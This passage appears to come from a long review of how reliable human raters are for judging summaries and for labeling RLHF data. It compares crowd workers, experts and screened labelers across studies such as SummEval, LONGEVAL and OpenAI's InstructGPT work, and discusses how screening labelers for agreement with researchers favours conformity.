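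A halo effect alone would not produce a correlation of zero, because the workers' overall impressions could still match the experts'. But those impressions apparently differed too. The workers liked two of the dataset's own reference summaries, also scored in the paper, more than the experts did. One ends by telling readers to click for the latest Manchester United news, and the workers gave it 4.4 for relevance, while the experts gave it 2.3. Across all 20 pairs of averages for the five summaries, the correlation is about −0.1, though the researchers chose these examples to illustrate problems.

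Not every such difference should be treated as a mistake by the crowd. The experts studied summarization professionally or for a degree, and ordinary news readers may reasonably want different things from a summary. But no reader benefits from a summary that misidentifies who fell over. A worker who gives it almost the same score for factual consistency as the accurate version has missed the error or has not applied the definition.

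### An earlier warning about crowd workers

Fabbri and colleagues hired experts partly because of a study from ten years earlier. In *Non-Expert Evaluation of Summarization Systems is Risky*, Gillick and Liu (2010) asked Mechanical Turk workers to repeat part of the official evaluation from the 2009 Text Analysis Conference (TAC). Each system had produced 100-word summaries on 44 topics, using ten news articles per topic. Eight experts had scored the summaries from 1 to 10 for overall quality and linguistic quality, with one expert per summary.

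Gillick and Liu selected eight systems of varying quality and had two workers score each system summary for information content, linguistic quality and overall quality. To save time, they showed the workers the topic and two summaries written by experts instead of the news articles. The complete evaluation cost $55.

| System | Overall, experts | Overall, workers | Linguistic, experts | Linguistic, workers | Content, workers |
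|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.16 | 7.03 | 5.64 | 7.27 | 7.27 |
| B | 4.84 | 6.78 | 5.27 | 6.97 | 6.78 |
| C | 4.50 | 6.51 | 4.93 | 6.85 | 6.49 |
| D | 4.20 | 6.15 | 4.09 | 6.59 | 6.50 |
| E | 3.91 | 6.19 | 4.70 | 6.54 | 6.58 |
| F | 3.64 | 7.06 | 6.70 | 7.78 | 6.56 |
| G | 3.57 | 5.82 | 3.43 | 6.33 | 6.28 |
| H | 3.20 | 5.75 | 5.23 | 6.06 | 5.62 |

The most striking difference was over system F, which copied the opening sentences of the most recent article. Both groups gave it the highest score for linguistic quality, as might be expected of sentences a journalist wrote to be read together. The experts ranked it sixth for overall quality, but the workers ranked it first. The workers ranked it only fourth for content, so they did distinguish how well it read from how much it covered, but their overall scores mostly followed how well it read.

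The workers did better than the paper's title suggests, except on system F. Among the other seven systems, their average overall scores put 20 of the 21 pairs in the same order as the experts' scores. Most of these pairs were not statistically distinct because the differences were too noisy, and a real evaluation cannot leave out the systems that mislead its raters. Still, the workers mainly failed in one specific way, by confusing readability with quality.

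Gillick and Liu also report that differences between raters explained 44% of the variation in the workers' scores and 28% in the experts', while differences between systems explained 5% and 13%, respectively. The 44% is weaker evidence that workers had different standards than it appears. Workers completed just over five tasks each on average, which implies well over 100 workers. Fitting a separate average for each worker to 352 scores could explain around a third of the variation even if they all had the same standards.

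Each summary had only one expert score, so the study cannot show whether experts agreed with each other more than workers did. Two workers who scored the same summary differed by 2.4 points on average. Different systems sometimes submitted identical summaries, which makes it possible to estimate the stability of an expert's scores. In 226 pairs of identical summaries, the same expert gave both copies the same overall score 53% of the time and scores within one point of each other 93% of the time. The average difference was 0.54 points, much smaller than the difference between two workers, but it measures stability, not agreement between experts. An expert who scored every summary on a topic may also have recognised the duplicates.

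The workers never saw the articles, so they had less information than the experts. They also had a strong incentive to conform by guessing what others would say, because the instructions warned that Gillick and Liu would reject work that deviated from other workers' average scores. Any agreement this warning produced is therefore weak evidence of careful reading. In practice, Gillick and Liu rejected nearly 30% of the work because workers had finished in under 25 seconds, often after giving every summary a 10.

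Gillick and Liu suggest giving non-experts a task that isolates content from style. One candidate is the Pyramid method, which checks which facts from expert summaries appear in the summary being judged. *Crowdsourcing Lightweight Pyramids* (2019) later adapted this method for crowd workers. When raters are asked whether a summary contains a particular fact, their overall impression of it has much less influence on their answer.

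### How later papers use the expert scores

Later work often relies on *SummEval* without mentioning that its experts revised their scores after seeing one another's. For example, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Small Language Models for News Summarization*, write that only experts are suitable for judging summaries, and cite the experts' "significantly higher agreement" in the *SummEval* data.

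The comparison almost certainly uses the scores that the experts revised after conferring, whereas the crowd workers did not confer. The published dataset contains only one set of scores from the three experts. Haldar and Hockenmaier's lowest alpha for the experts was 0.398, for relevance, and their alphas for fluency and factual consistency were 0.588 and 0.798. The first-round scores had an overall alpha of 0.413, so they could hardly have produced such high values.

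Haldar and Hockenmaier report both rounds but attribute the workers' lower agreement to "more limited task comprehension". That agreement is poor evidence that the workers misunderstood the dimensions, though they may well have, because the experts agreed even less before they conferred. On relevance, the workers agreed more than the experts did even after the experts revised their scores.

This seems to contradict Xu and colleagues, who found higher expert agreement on relevance specifically. However, they compared how each rater ranked the models over all 100 articles, not how each scored individual summaries. As with the 2020 translations, such rankings can be steady even when individual judgments are not, though they are less steady for a worker who gives the models nearly the same scores.

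Xu and colleagues' own evaluation shows that agreement on rankings depends strongly on which systems are compared. Six people, described only as highly educated, rated the relevance of five newer models' summaries of 20 BBC articles from 2024. Their standards differed widely. For example, their average scores for Llama 3.2 3B ranged from 1.15 to 3.15 out of 5. Yet all six ranked nine of the ten pairs of models in the same order, and they split three to three on the remaining pair, the two best models.

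## Crowd workers selected by test to judge summaries

The *SummEval* crowd workers did not have to pass a test, and their scores were almost unrelated to the experts'. One remedy is to test many workers and keep the best, which *A Needle in a Haystack* (Zhang, Mille and colleagues, 2022) tried on Mechanical Turk.

### From 200 workers to eight

The researchers began with 200 workers in the United States who had more than 1,000 approved tasks and an approval rate of at least 99%. They selected among them in two stages:

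1. **Qualification.** Workers studied definitions and examples of six qualities, such as grammaticality and faithfulness to the article. They then judged whether each of three summaries had each quality, and the researchers compared their answers with their own. An instruction to ignore the task and select particular answers caught workers who were not reading.
2. **Endurance.** Workers read ten articles and scored four summaries of each from 1 to 10 for how well they captured the important information. To pass, they only had to finish.

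| Stage | Workers left |
|---|---|
| Started the qualification test | 200 |
| Followed the instruction to select particular answers | 138 |
| Made at most one mistake | 26 |
| Began the endurance task | 19 |
| Finished the endurance task | 12 |
| Finished the final rating task | 8 |

The first stage measures conformity to the researchers' judgments, and the second measures persistence. Neither measures agreement between workers. The whole procedure cost $514, or about $43 for each of the 12 workers who passed both stages.

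The qualification test had at most 18 yes-or-no judgments, few enough for luck to matter. A worker who is right 80% of the time would pass at least about 10% of the time, and only 13% of all workers passed. The endurance stage did not remove every careless worker. One of the 12 who finished it usually submitted scores in less time than it takes to read the article. Without that worker, alpha on the endurance task rises from 0.396 to 0.454.

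### Agreement with each other but not with experts

In the final task, workers compared machine-written summaries with a reference summary. For each pair, they scored from 1 to 5 how much of each summary's content was also in the other. Zhang and colleagues gave the same task to workers who met only the basic requirements and to eight workers from CloudResearch, a service that helps researchers recruit reliable raters.

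| Raters | Alpha |
|---|---|
| Eight selected workers | 0.534 |
| Eight CloudResearch workers | 0.513 |
| 276 unselected workers | 0.080 |

Selection clearly raised agreement. If alpha is treated as one rater's reliability, the Spearman-Brown formula implies that the average of about 13 unselected workers would be as reliable as one selected worker. In practice it might take more, because the formula predicts a reliability of 0.30 for the average of five unselected workers, but alpha only reached 0.188 when the researchers took the median score of each group of five.

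Removing bad raters afterwards worked less well. Excluding workers who had answered too fast or completed fewer than three tasks left alpha almost unchanged. The researchers also tried MACE, a program that estimates each worker's competence from everyone's answers. Keeping the 19.2% of workers with the highest estimates gave an alpha of 0.380. A stricter threshold gave 0.754, but left only 18 of the 30 tasks with any ratings, and an average of 1.2 workers on each. The higher figure is also partly circular, because MACE gives higher estimates to workers whose answers fit with other people's, and the researchers then measured agreement on those same answers.

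The selected workers agreed with one another at least as well as experts did. On the endurance task, three researchers in language generation had an alpha of 0.201, about half the workers' 0.396. On 50 questions from the final task, a group of experts had an alpha of 0.52, close to the workers' 0.534 for the whole task.

But on those 50 questions, the selected workers' median scores had a rank correlation of only 0.03 with the experts' medians. The correlation was 0.10 for the workers MACE had kept and 0.08 for the CloudResearch workers. The 95% confidence interval for the selected workers runs from −0.61 to 0.65, which Zhang and colleagues consider too wide to draw any conclusion about how well the workers matched the experts.

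Even so, the workers and experts seem unlikely to have shared a standard. If they had been judging the same thing equally well, the two alphas imply that their scores would have correlated at nearly 0.8 with only two experts, and more strongly with a larger group. This estimate is rough because the formula applies to averages, not medians, but it is above the top of the interval. The experts' answers were also not arbitrary, since GPT-4's scores correlated with them at 0.83.

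In one case, the reference said that it is rare for a chief executive not to speak to the press. The machine's entire summary was "Chinese entrepreneurs are a familiar sight." Raters scored how much of the machine's content was also in the reference. The selected workers and the CloudResearch workers each gave a median of 5, meaning all of it, while the experts gave 1, which is clearly right.

The selected workers had agreed with the experts on the qualification test, but apparently did not on a different question. They may have misunderstood the new scale in similar ways. Zhang and colleagues suggest adding a correctness check to the endurance stage, since their procedure produces high agreement but does not guarantee right answers.

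### Errors with known answers

Researchers can check whether raters are correct by planting errors themselves, as Krishna, Bransom and colleagues (2023) did in *LONGEVAL* to choose raters for long summaries. Candidates read a science fiction story and a summary with one clause highlighted, and decided whether the story supported that clause. In half the cases, the researchers had altered the clause by swapping a name or other detail or adding a negation, and had then checked by hand that the story did not support it.

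They first tried Mechanical Turk workers with the platform's "Master's" qualification and an approval rate of at least 90%. They then tried freelancers with professional writing experience from the hiring site Upwork. The last column of the table is an estimate of the kappa each group would have if its members were equally accurate and made their mistakes independently. With half the clauses altered, this kappa is (2a − 1)², where a is the accuracy.

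| Raters | Accuracy | Kappa | Kappa expected from accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical Turk workers | 62% | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| Freelancers | 90% | 0.71 | 0.64 |

Guessing would give 50% accuracy, so despite their good records, the workers were only about a quarter of the way from chance to perfect. The freelancers were more accurate and agreed more with each other, and their accuracy explains most of their agreement. The workers agreed slightly more than their accuracy predicts, perhaps because the same clauses misled several of them, but a difference this small could also be due to chance.

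Some of the crowd workers may have been good even though their average accuracy was 62%. The average would be the same if 30% of them had an accuracy of 90% and the rest guessed. A test could then find the good ones, but about three workers would have to be tested for each one found. Among the freelancers, six of the nine that Krishna and colleagues tested scored at least 85%, the threshold for hiring. The researchers do not state whether the freelancers' 90% average includes the three who scored lower. If it doesn't, selection accounts for part of the gap between the freelancers and the crowd workers.

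Planted errors separate accuracy from conformity because the right answer does not depend on anyone's opinion of the summary. If an expert overlooks a swapped name and the expert's labels are the answer key, a candidate who notices the swap loses a point and one who misses it gains a point. If the swap was planted, the scoring is reversed. Candidates also cannot do well by learning the expert's preferences.

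The method assumes that the unaltered clauses are correct, and it cannot test judgments that have no definite answer, such as relevance. A swapped name may also be easier to spot than the errors a model makes.

The freelancers' agreement held up on real summaries of stories, where three freelancers judged each clause, with a kappa of 0.74. On summaries of biomedical articles, kappa was 0.53, even though Krishna and colleagues used only the three freelancers with experience of reading such articles. The real summaries had no answer key, so these figures do not show whether the freelancers' accuracy also held up.

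### Smaller questions for the same workers

Another approach is to change the task instead of the raters. In *Revisiting the Gold Standard*, Liu, Fabbri and colleagues (2022) used a version of the Pyramid method, which checks a summary for facts taken from a reference summary. For a report on a football match, the facts included "Oscar is Brazilian" and "David Ospina plays for Arsenal". Mechanical Turk workers checked each summary, and its score was the share of facts they found.

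The workers' alpha was about 0.75, compared with 0.49 for the *SummEval* crowd, but the two groups did different tasks. The *SummEval* workers read an article and gave opinions about four qualities of a summary. Liu and colleagues' workers only had to look for a given fact in a short text. The reference summary's writer had already chosen the important content, and the researchers had spent about 150 hours turning it into facts. Liu and colleagues' workers had also passed a qualification test, which the *SummEval* workers had not, so the two figures alone cannot show how much of the difference comes from the task and how much from the selection of workers.

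Liu and colleagues provide a better comparison because they also asked workers from the same qualified pool to score whole summaries from 1 to 5.

| Question | Text shown with the summary | Alpha |
|---|---|---|
| How good does this summary seem? | None | 0.35 |
| Does it capture the key points of the article? | Article | 0.22 |
| How similar is its content to the reference summary's? | Reference summary | 0.27 |
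| Does it contain this fact? | Reference summary and list of facts | 0.75 |

Workers who passed the test still did not agree about whole summaries. The third and fourth questions are the most similar, since both compare a summary with the reference, yet agreement was far higher when workers checked one fact at a time. Most of the gain in agreement therefore came from the change in task rather than from the test.

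Answers to the second question were also poor evidence about the articles. Across 12 summarization systems, the average scores workers gave with the article correlated at 0.926 with those given without it, and at 0.875 with summary length. In a small analysis of four workers, each worker's scores with the article were closer to their own scores without it (0.404) than to other workers' scores with it (0.188). The workers seem to have come to the task with settled preferences, including one for longer summaries.

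Counting facts avoids this problem but measures something narrower. Workers who had the article preferred GPT-3's summaries to those of three other models, and scored the human-written references lowest. But GPT-3's summaries included 26.8% of the facts in the references, the smallest share of the four models, while the best model's included 42.9%. GPT-3 may have chosen different facts that were just as important, and workers who agree that a fact is missing may not agree that the summary needed it.

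Liu and colleagues showed that their workers agreed more on the small questions. The workers were probably also more accurate on them, because anyone can check whether a summary calls Oscar Brazilian, but the study didn't plant errors to confirm this.

Krishna and colleagues also compared clause-by-clause judgments of a summary's faithfulness with single scores for the whole summary, using different professional raters for each method. When raters judged clause by clause, their scores for a summary had an average standard deviation of 7.8 points out of 100, compared with 14.0 for whole-summary scores. Both methods ranked the systems in the same order.

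Part of this improvement comes from averaging. If a rater misjudges 10% of clauses at random, the standard deviation is 30 points for one clause but 6 for the average of 25 clauses. When only half of each summary's clauses were used, the standard deviation rose by 30–40%, close to the 41% expected from averaging. Clause-by-clause scores can therefore be steadier even if raters judge each clause no better than before.

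Krishna and colleagues tried highlighting the sentences in the story that seemed most relevant to each clause, but this did not help. On planted errors, freelancers were right 93% of the time without highlights and 92% with them, and kappa fell from 0.71 to 0.64.

### Workers who answer with a language model

Selecting workers by test and asking them small questions both assume that a person gives the answers. By 2023 this was doubtful for written work. *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023) examined summaries by Mechanical Turk workers and concluded that language models had produced a large part of such text. In *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023), 168 workers on the platform Prolific summarized scientific abstracts, and a program trained to recognise machine-written summaries checked them. It flagged about a third of the summaries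 overall. The rate was 55% among the 53% of workers who had copied and pasted text, and 9% among the others.

Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had collected written answers from crowd workers, 44 had noticed workers using language models, including 31 who had taken precautions such as warnings or attention checks. The most common signs were the writing style and unusually fast completion. These figures count researchers who noticed the problem, so they do not show what share of workers use models.

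The survey covers written answers, and ratings may be harder to check. A score of 4 out of 5 has no writing style, so the main clue is speed, which a worker can hide by waiting before submitting.

A qualification test could favour workers who copy from a model. In *A Needle in a Haystack*, GPT-4 agreed with the experts far more than the selected workers did, so a worker who pasted the questions into GPT-4 would probably have done well on a test of conformity to experts. Workers who copied from the same model would also agree with one another. Planting errors for workers to find does not solve this, because a correct answer does not show that a person worked it out.

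*Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to detect copying in multiple-choice ratings. The researcher asks a language model the same questions, then groups the questions by the model's answer. Within each group, workers gain credit when they agree on a question and lose credit when their answers to two different questions match.

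Suppose the model prefers answer A in each of 100 comparisons. Two workers who copy it always choose A, so their answers match 100% of the time on both the same comparison and different ones, and their score is 1 − 1 = 0. Two other workers judge for themselves, and both choose A in the same 70 comparisons and B in the other 30. Their answers always match on the same comparison but match only 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time on different ones, so their score is 1 − 0.58 = 0.42.

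In tests with simulated cheats, the method was more robust than the alternatives on groups that mixed honest and dishonest workers. It is suited to catching workers who copy some or all of their answers outright, and works best when they copy from the same model that the researcher used. Workers who combine their own judgment with the model's are harder to catch, and detecting them may require many questions with known answers.

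The method also relies on people knowing something the model does not. If two honest workers chose A in all 100 comparisons because A was better, they would score zero too. The method therefore cannot distinguish careful raters from copyists on questions that models answer correctly.

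## Labelers screened by agreement with the researchers

Chatbot developers also test raters before relying on them. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a survey of the field, lists two standard criteria for screening labelers: agreement with other labelers and agreement with experts. In the projects described here that screened labelers, the experts were mostly the researchers, who knew a great deal about language models but not necessarily about the medical, legal or literary questions people ask a chatbot. A labeler who passes such a test has shown agreement with the researchers but may not know the subject.

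### How labelers' choices train a chatbot

In RLHF, labelers see two or more answers to the same prompt and choose the best. Developers use these choices to train a reward model, a program that gives any answer a numerical score. During training, the program adjusts its scores until the gap between two answers predicts the labelers' choice as well as possible:

probability of preferring A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

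A gap of 0 predicts an even split, a gap of 1 predicts that labelers will choose A 73% of the time, and a gap of 3 predicts 95%. The developers then train the chatbot to write answers that score highly, with a penalty for straying too far from how it wrote before this training.

Random disagreement between labelers narrows the gaps between answers' scores, but the better answer still scores higher, and more labels can make up for the disagreement. A shared preference is more harmful. If the labelers all favour longer answers, the chatbot learns to write longer answers.

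### Agreement in three OpenAI projects

Three papers from OpenAI report how well labelers and researchers agreed. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) trained models to continue stories in a cheerful or descriptive style and to summarize Reddit posts and news articles. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) used the Reddit posts again and supervised the labelers much more closely. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied training from human feedback to the wide range of requests that customers sent to OpenAI's models, and named the resulting models InstructGPT.

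The table gives raw agreement, with a chance-corrected value in brackets.

| Task | Options | Researchers with each other | Researchers with labelers | Labelers with each other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheerful stories, 2019 | 4 | 62% (0.49) | 44% (0.25) | 38% (0.17) |
| Reddit summaries, 2019 | 4 | 61% (0.48) | 38% (0.17) | 46% (0.28) |
| Reddit summaries, 2020, one subset | 2 | 73% (0.46) | 77% (0.54) | – |
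| Reddit summaries, 2020, training data | 2 | – | 73% (0.46) | 72% (0.44) |
| Customer requests, 2022, screened labelers | 2 | – | – | 72.6% (0.45) |
| Customer requests, 2022, unscreened labelers | 2 | – | – | 77.3% (0.55) |

The correction assumes that people who guess choose every option equally often, so they would agree 25% of the time with four options and 50% with two.

Correcting for chance does not make the four-way and two-way figures comparable. Suppose two people agree on which two of four summaries are better, but each chooses at random within the better pair and within the worse pair. Asked for the best of the four, they agree half the time, which is 0.33 after correction. Asked to compare the summaries two at a time, they always agree on four of the six possible pairs and agree half the time on the other two, so the same opinions give 83% agreement, or 0.67 after correction.

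Stiennon and colleagues left out comparisons in which either person had no preference, which probably removed some of the hardest ones. Ouyang and colleagues instead encouraged labelers to mark ties. If ties counted as a third outcome and labelers used all three outcomes equally often, chance agreement would be 33%, and the two values for 2022 would rise to 0.59 and 0.66.

### Labelers with a standard of their own

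Ziegler and colleagues hired labelers through Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, and explained each task with short instructions and up to about 100 example comparisons. Scale taught the task to a few trusted labelers and collected items on which several of them agreed. It mixed these items into its freelancers' work as hidden test questions and dropped those who did badly on them. Scale sometimes checked labels against the researchers' own, but the freelancers mainly had to match the trusted labelers. If the trusted labelers had misunderstood what the researchers wanted, the test would have favored freelancers who labeled according to the same misunderstanding.

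For each of two tasks, two of the researchers checked the results by labelling 100 items that five labelers had also answered. The main text gives 38% and 46% as agreement between researchers and labelers, but the appendix gives them as agreement between labelers. The table above follows the appendix, which lists every comparison separately with its margin of error.

On the stories, the labelers mostly judged as the researchers did, but with more random error. If two groups judge the same thing and differ only in random error, agreement between them should be roughly the geometric mean of the agreement within each group. The predicted value is therefore √(0.49 × 0.17), or about 0.29, and the actual value was 0.25.

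On the summaries, the same calculation gives 0.37, but the actual value was 0.17. The margin of error on the 38% is five points, so chance probably doesn't explain the whole difference. The labelers seem to have been judging something the researchers were not.

The labelers may have been favoring copied text. The model trained on their choices copied whole sentences 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news articles. Labelers preferred its summaries to the human-written ones for 96% of posts and 84% of articles. They slightly preferred the first three sentences of the text to the model's summaries. Ziegler and colleagues suspect that some labelers looked for copied sentences as a quick way to check accuracy.

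The labelers preferred copied sentences consistently enough for a model to learn to copy, producing what the researchers called "smart copiers". The preference worked as a test of accuracy. The researchers found that 26 of 30 Reddit summaries from the model that copied were accurate, compared with 8 of 30 from a model trained on human-written summaries. But they also wanted summaries that covered the main points, and sentences copied whole from a post may not do that.

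Ziegler and colleagues doubted that more labels would solve every problem with a task as ambiguous as choosing the best of four summaries. They suggested asking labelers to describe what is wrong with a summary instead. Two labelers who disagree about which problem is worst may still agree that both problems are real.

### Closer supervision of the labelers

A year later, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI stated explicitly that they wanted summaries that were as good as possible "according to our judgments". They hired labelers because they could not make all the comparisons themselves.

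New labelers began with paid training on a shared set of comparisons. On some comparisons, they were shown immediately which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The researchers kept labelers who were fast enough and agreed with them often enough, and later dismissed the weakest performers. The researchers also answered questions in a shared chat room, held office hours and sometimes discussed disagreements with individual labelers by video call. Labelers had to write down what they thought each summary meant before reading the post, which exposed ambiguities they might otherwise have missed.

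In one subset of the data, labelers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time (±2 points), and the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time (±4 points). Given these margins of error and the single subset, the figures do not show that labelers matched the researchers better than the researchers matched each other. Across all the training data, labelers and researchers agreed 73% of the time.

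The supervision still seems to have worked. In 2019, labelers agreed with the researchers about summaries far less often than the researchers agreed with each other. In 2020, they agreed with the researchers about as often as the researchers agreed with each other. Each comparison is within a single project, so the change from four options to two does not affect it much. It is unclear from these comparisons whether the training, the selection or the constant feedback made the difference.

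Most of the remaining disagreement looks like random error. When Stiennon and colleagues took the majority vote of three labelers, agreement with the researchers rose from 72% to 77%. If everyone were equally accurate and made independent mistakes, the expected figure would be 78%. If the labelers had consistently applied a standard of their own, the majority vote would have raised agreement less. But this calculation cannot detect a bias that labelers and researchers share, including one the labelers picked up from the researchers' feedback.

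The researchers arrived at their own standard partly through discussion. Working separately, they agreed with each other about 65% of the time on the hardest comparisons and about 80% on the easiest. After discussing the comparisons, they agreed about 95% of the time. Like the agreement among the *SummEval* experts who revised their scores together, the 95% figure does not measure independent agreement.

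Leaving out the labels of workers with poorer agreement did not improve the reward model further, and including labels that workers gave with little confidence was better than omitting them. This suggests that once screening has removed the worst raters, the benefit of extra data from a mediocre labeler outweighs the noise it adds. These workers had all passed the initial test, so the finding does not mean that developers can safely use unscreened workers.

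Stiennon and colleagues also checked whether the labelers' standards changed over time. Most batches included comparisons between human-written summaries and summaries from one fixed model, and the labelers chose each at a roughly constant rate. The group's average preference was therefore stable, but individual labelers could still have changed their answers on particular pairs, as long as the changes cancelled out.

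### Screening for InstructGPT

For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues selected about 40 contractors from Upwork and Scale AI. They used four criteria:

1. **Sensitive content.** Candidates marked texts that might provoke strong negative feelings, such as violent or political ones, and the researchers compared the marks with their own.
2. **Rankings.** Candidates ranked several answers to the same prompt, and the researchers again compared the results with their own.
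3. **Writing.** Candidates wrote responses to delicate prompts, and the researchers rated them from 1 to 7.
4. **Range.** Candidates said for which topics or cultural groups they felt able to identify sensitive speech.

The researchers used soft cutoffs of 75% agreement for the first two criteria and a score of 6 for the third, but the final choice was subjective. The first three criteria measure candidates against the researchers' opinions. The researchers did not screen for knowledge of particular subjects, though they generally told labelers to skip evaluations that required expertise they lacked. In a voluntary survey of 19 labelers, all but two had a university degree.

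The strictness of a 75% cutoff depends on how the answer key was made. Suppose these researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time, as in 2020, and that their disagreements were random errors. A typical researcher would then narrowly fail a test based on one colleague's rankings, but would score about 84% against a consensus from which discussion had removed the errors. Ouyang and colleagues describe the key for the rankings only as "researcher labels".

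### Higher agreement without screening

Ouyang and colleagues also hired a second group of labelers from the same suppliers, without the screening test, to see whether people outside the original team would like InstructGPT too. These labelers produced no training data. They agreed with each other 77.3% of the time (±1.3 points), compared with 72.6% (±1.5 points) for the screened labelers, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

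If screening were the main reason that labelers agreed, the unscreened group should have had lower agreement. The result therefore gives no support to the idea that matching the researchers makes labelers more consistent with one another. It does not prove that screening reduced agreement either, because the two groups may have differed in several other ways:

- **The comparisons may have been easier.** The second group worked only on evaluation, where some of the models differed greatly in quality. Much of the training data compared answers from the same model. In the 2020 project, the choice of summaries alone moved agreement between researchers by 15 points, three times the gap between these two groups.
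- **The instructions were different.** In training, labelers had to put helpfulness first. In the final evaluations, they had to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, which may be easier to apply consistently. The researchers also revised the training instructions during the project, so labels from different months may reflect different rules.
- **Screening favoured variety.** The fourth criterion was meant to produce a team that could recognise offence against many different groups. Such a team may notice more and disagree more.
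- **The second group may have used a simpler rule.** They may, for example, have favoured the longer or more polite answer. Their agreement with the researchers could reveal this, but the paper compares the groups mainly by how they ranked the models.

Both groups preferred InstructGPT to the older GPT-3 at about the same rate. This is weak evidence that they judged individual answers the same way, because raters who disagree about single items can still rank systems alike, as raters of the 2020 translations did.

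The suppliers may also have removed careless workers before either group arrived. That would help explain why this result differs from the Mechanical Turk experiment on summaries, in which selected workers agreed far more than unselected ones. A screening test can raise agreement a lot when many people in the pool are not trying, but among conscientious people it mostly selects people by their opinions.

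Ouyang and colleagues also tested how far the labelers who produced the training data shared a standard. They divided the labelers into five groups, trained reward models on four groups and had the models predict the choices of the fifth. The models were right 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for labelers whose choices they had been trained on. The small drop suggests that the labelers judged similarly, but the experiment cannot show how much of this similarity came from screening, the instructions or ordinary good sense.

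### Stricter answer keys

Some later projects required much closer agreement. For *BeaverTails* (2023), a dataset about the safety of chatbot answers, a data supplier provided 70 full-time crowd workers, who each had to match the research team's answers on at least 90% of a test. *Safe RLHF* (2023), which trained a chatbot with separate judgments of helpfulness and harmlessness, used the same threshold.

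In *Safe RLHF*, the checks continued after hiring. The supplier's staff reviewed each batch of labels first. The researchers then examined at least 10% of the batch and accepted it only if they agreed with at least 90% of the sampled labels. For a hypothetical batch of 500 labels, they would check 50 and accept the batch only if they disagreed with five or fewer. A batch with a true agreement rate of 95% would pass about 96% of the time, and one with a rate of 85% about 22% of the time.

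Screening labelers for agreement with the researchers also produces agreement between the labelers. Two labelers who each match the researchers on 90% of yes-or-no questions, and make independent errors, will agree with each other on 82% of them. This figure is the same whether the researchers' answers are right or wrong, so agreement among screened labelers is not independent support for those answers.

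*Safe RLHF* also shows why the researchers felt they needed the rule. Crowd workers had trouble with "artificially decoupled preference dimensions", meaning they struggled to judge an answer's helpfulness without considering its harmfulness. The researchers wrote two guides to bring the workers closer to the research team's view. People do not normally separate these qualities, so a labeler who had not learned the researchers' distinction could have given perfectly stable ratings and still failed the screening.

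### Three roles for a labeler

Whether conformity is a fault depends on the labelers' role. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) distinguishes three roles. Labelers can extend the designers' judgments to cases the designers have no time to consider. They can provide evidence about facts or about what a community believes. Or they can have authority, meaning their choices give the designers a reason to act even if the designers disagree, much as a legislature's decisions do.

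| Role | Whom to hire | What disagreement between labelers usually means |
|---|---|---|
| Extension | People likely to choose as the designers would | Somebody has misjudged what the designers want |
| Evidence about facts | People who know the subject | Somebody is wrong |
| Evidence about a community's views | A representative group, or people who know the community well | Opinions in the community differ |
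| Authority | A random or representative group of the public | Opinions differ, and a fair procedure has to settle the matter |

A test against the designers' own labels suits only the first role. Labelers who are supposed to provide evidence are most useful when they know something the designers don't, and the test will sometimes mark them down for it. If labelers are supposed to represent the public, removing those who disagree with the designers defeats the purpose. Coyne adds that agreement between labelers is also the wrong measure of quality for the last two rows of the table, where there is no reason to expect people to agree.

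Coyne places all three OpenAI projects in the first row, and the papers largely support this reading. Ouyang and colleagues write that "we are aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study", and warn that their labelers do not represent everyone who will use or be affected by the models.

On this account, screening by agreement with researchers selects for conformity by design. Suppose one candidate has firm, well-informed opinions that differ from the researchers' on a third of the items, and another has no firm opinions but correctly guesses what the researchers want 80% of the time. A 75% cutoff rejects the first and accepts the second, even though the first would repeat every choice if asked again. The test can remove careless candidates and so improve consistency, but it cannot distinguish them from candidates who disagree for good reasons.

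In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic mostly let crowd workers decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, and did not filter them by agreement. They checked samples of the workers' writing and banned only a few people whose work was very poor. Coyne classes this as the evidence role, since the researchers hoped that a large and varied set of opinions would be as useful as a smaller, carefully filtered one. But about 20 workers supplied roughly 80% of the data, which is a small group to rely on for variety. The researchers also discussed hard cases with the workers in an online channel, and Coyne argues that this mixed the researchers' opinions into the evidence.

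### Mixed instructions

Projects often give labelers conflicting roles. Coyne points out that the InstructGPT team tested candidate labelers against its own judgments of sensitive content, but also asked them which groups they could speak for, as though they knew things the team didn't.

In its instructions, the team told labelers to make sure that answers were helpful, truthful and harmless, but didn't always say whether to apply the company's idea of harm, the public's or their own. For borderline cases, the team asked them "which output would you rather receive from a customer assistant". That question invites a personal preference, even though the team had chosen the labelers for matching its own views.

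Coyne suggests that confusion of this kind may partly explain why agreement between labelers is often low. That is plausible, but the paper is a philosophical analysis and does not test it. An experiment could ask one group of labelers "Which answer fits company policy?" and another "Which answer do you prefer?" If labelers in the first group agreed with each other more often than those in the second, some of the disagreement in current data would come from unclear instructions. If agreement were the same within both groups, differences in ability or values would be the more likely cause.

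Screening labelers by agreement can also obscure who is responsible for a chatbot's behavior. A company might say its chatbot reflects human preferences when it kept only the labelers who shared the company's preferences. If the chatbot then does harm, the public can appear to have helped decide how it should behave. Ouyang and colleagues avoid this by stating whose preferences they used.

### What a product team needs

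One argument for this screening is that a company building a product needs a shared standard. A reward model trained on the judgments of 40 people with different ideas of a good answer will learn a blend that nobody chose. The best evidence for this comes from the 2019 summaries. The labelers had their own standard, and the model that learned it was not the one the researchers had set out to build.

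Coyne accepts part of the reply for two reasons. Companies have a legitimate interest in how their products' output sounds to customers, so they may decide its style themselves. And if labelers only extend the designers' judgments, the company clearly remains responsible for the results.

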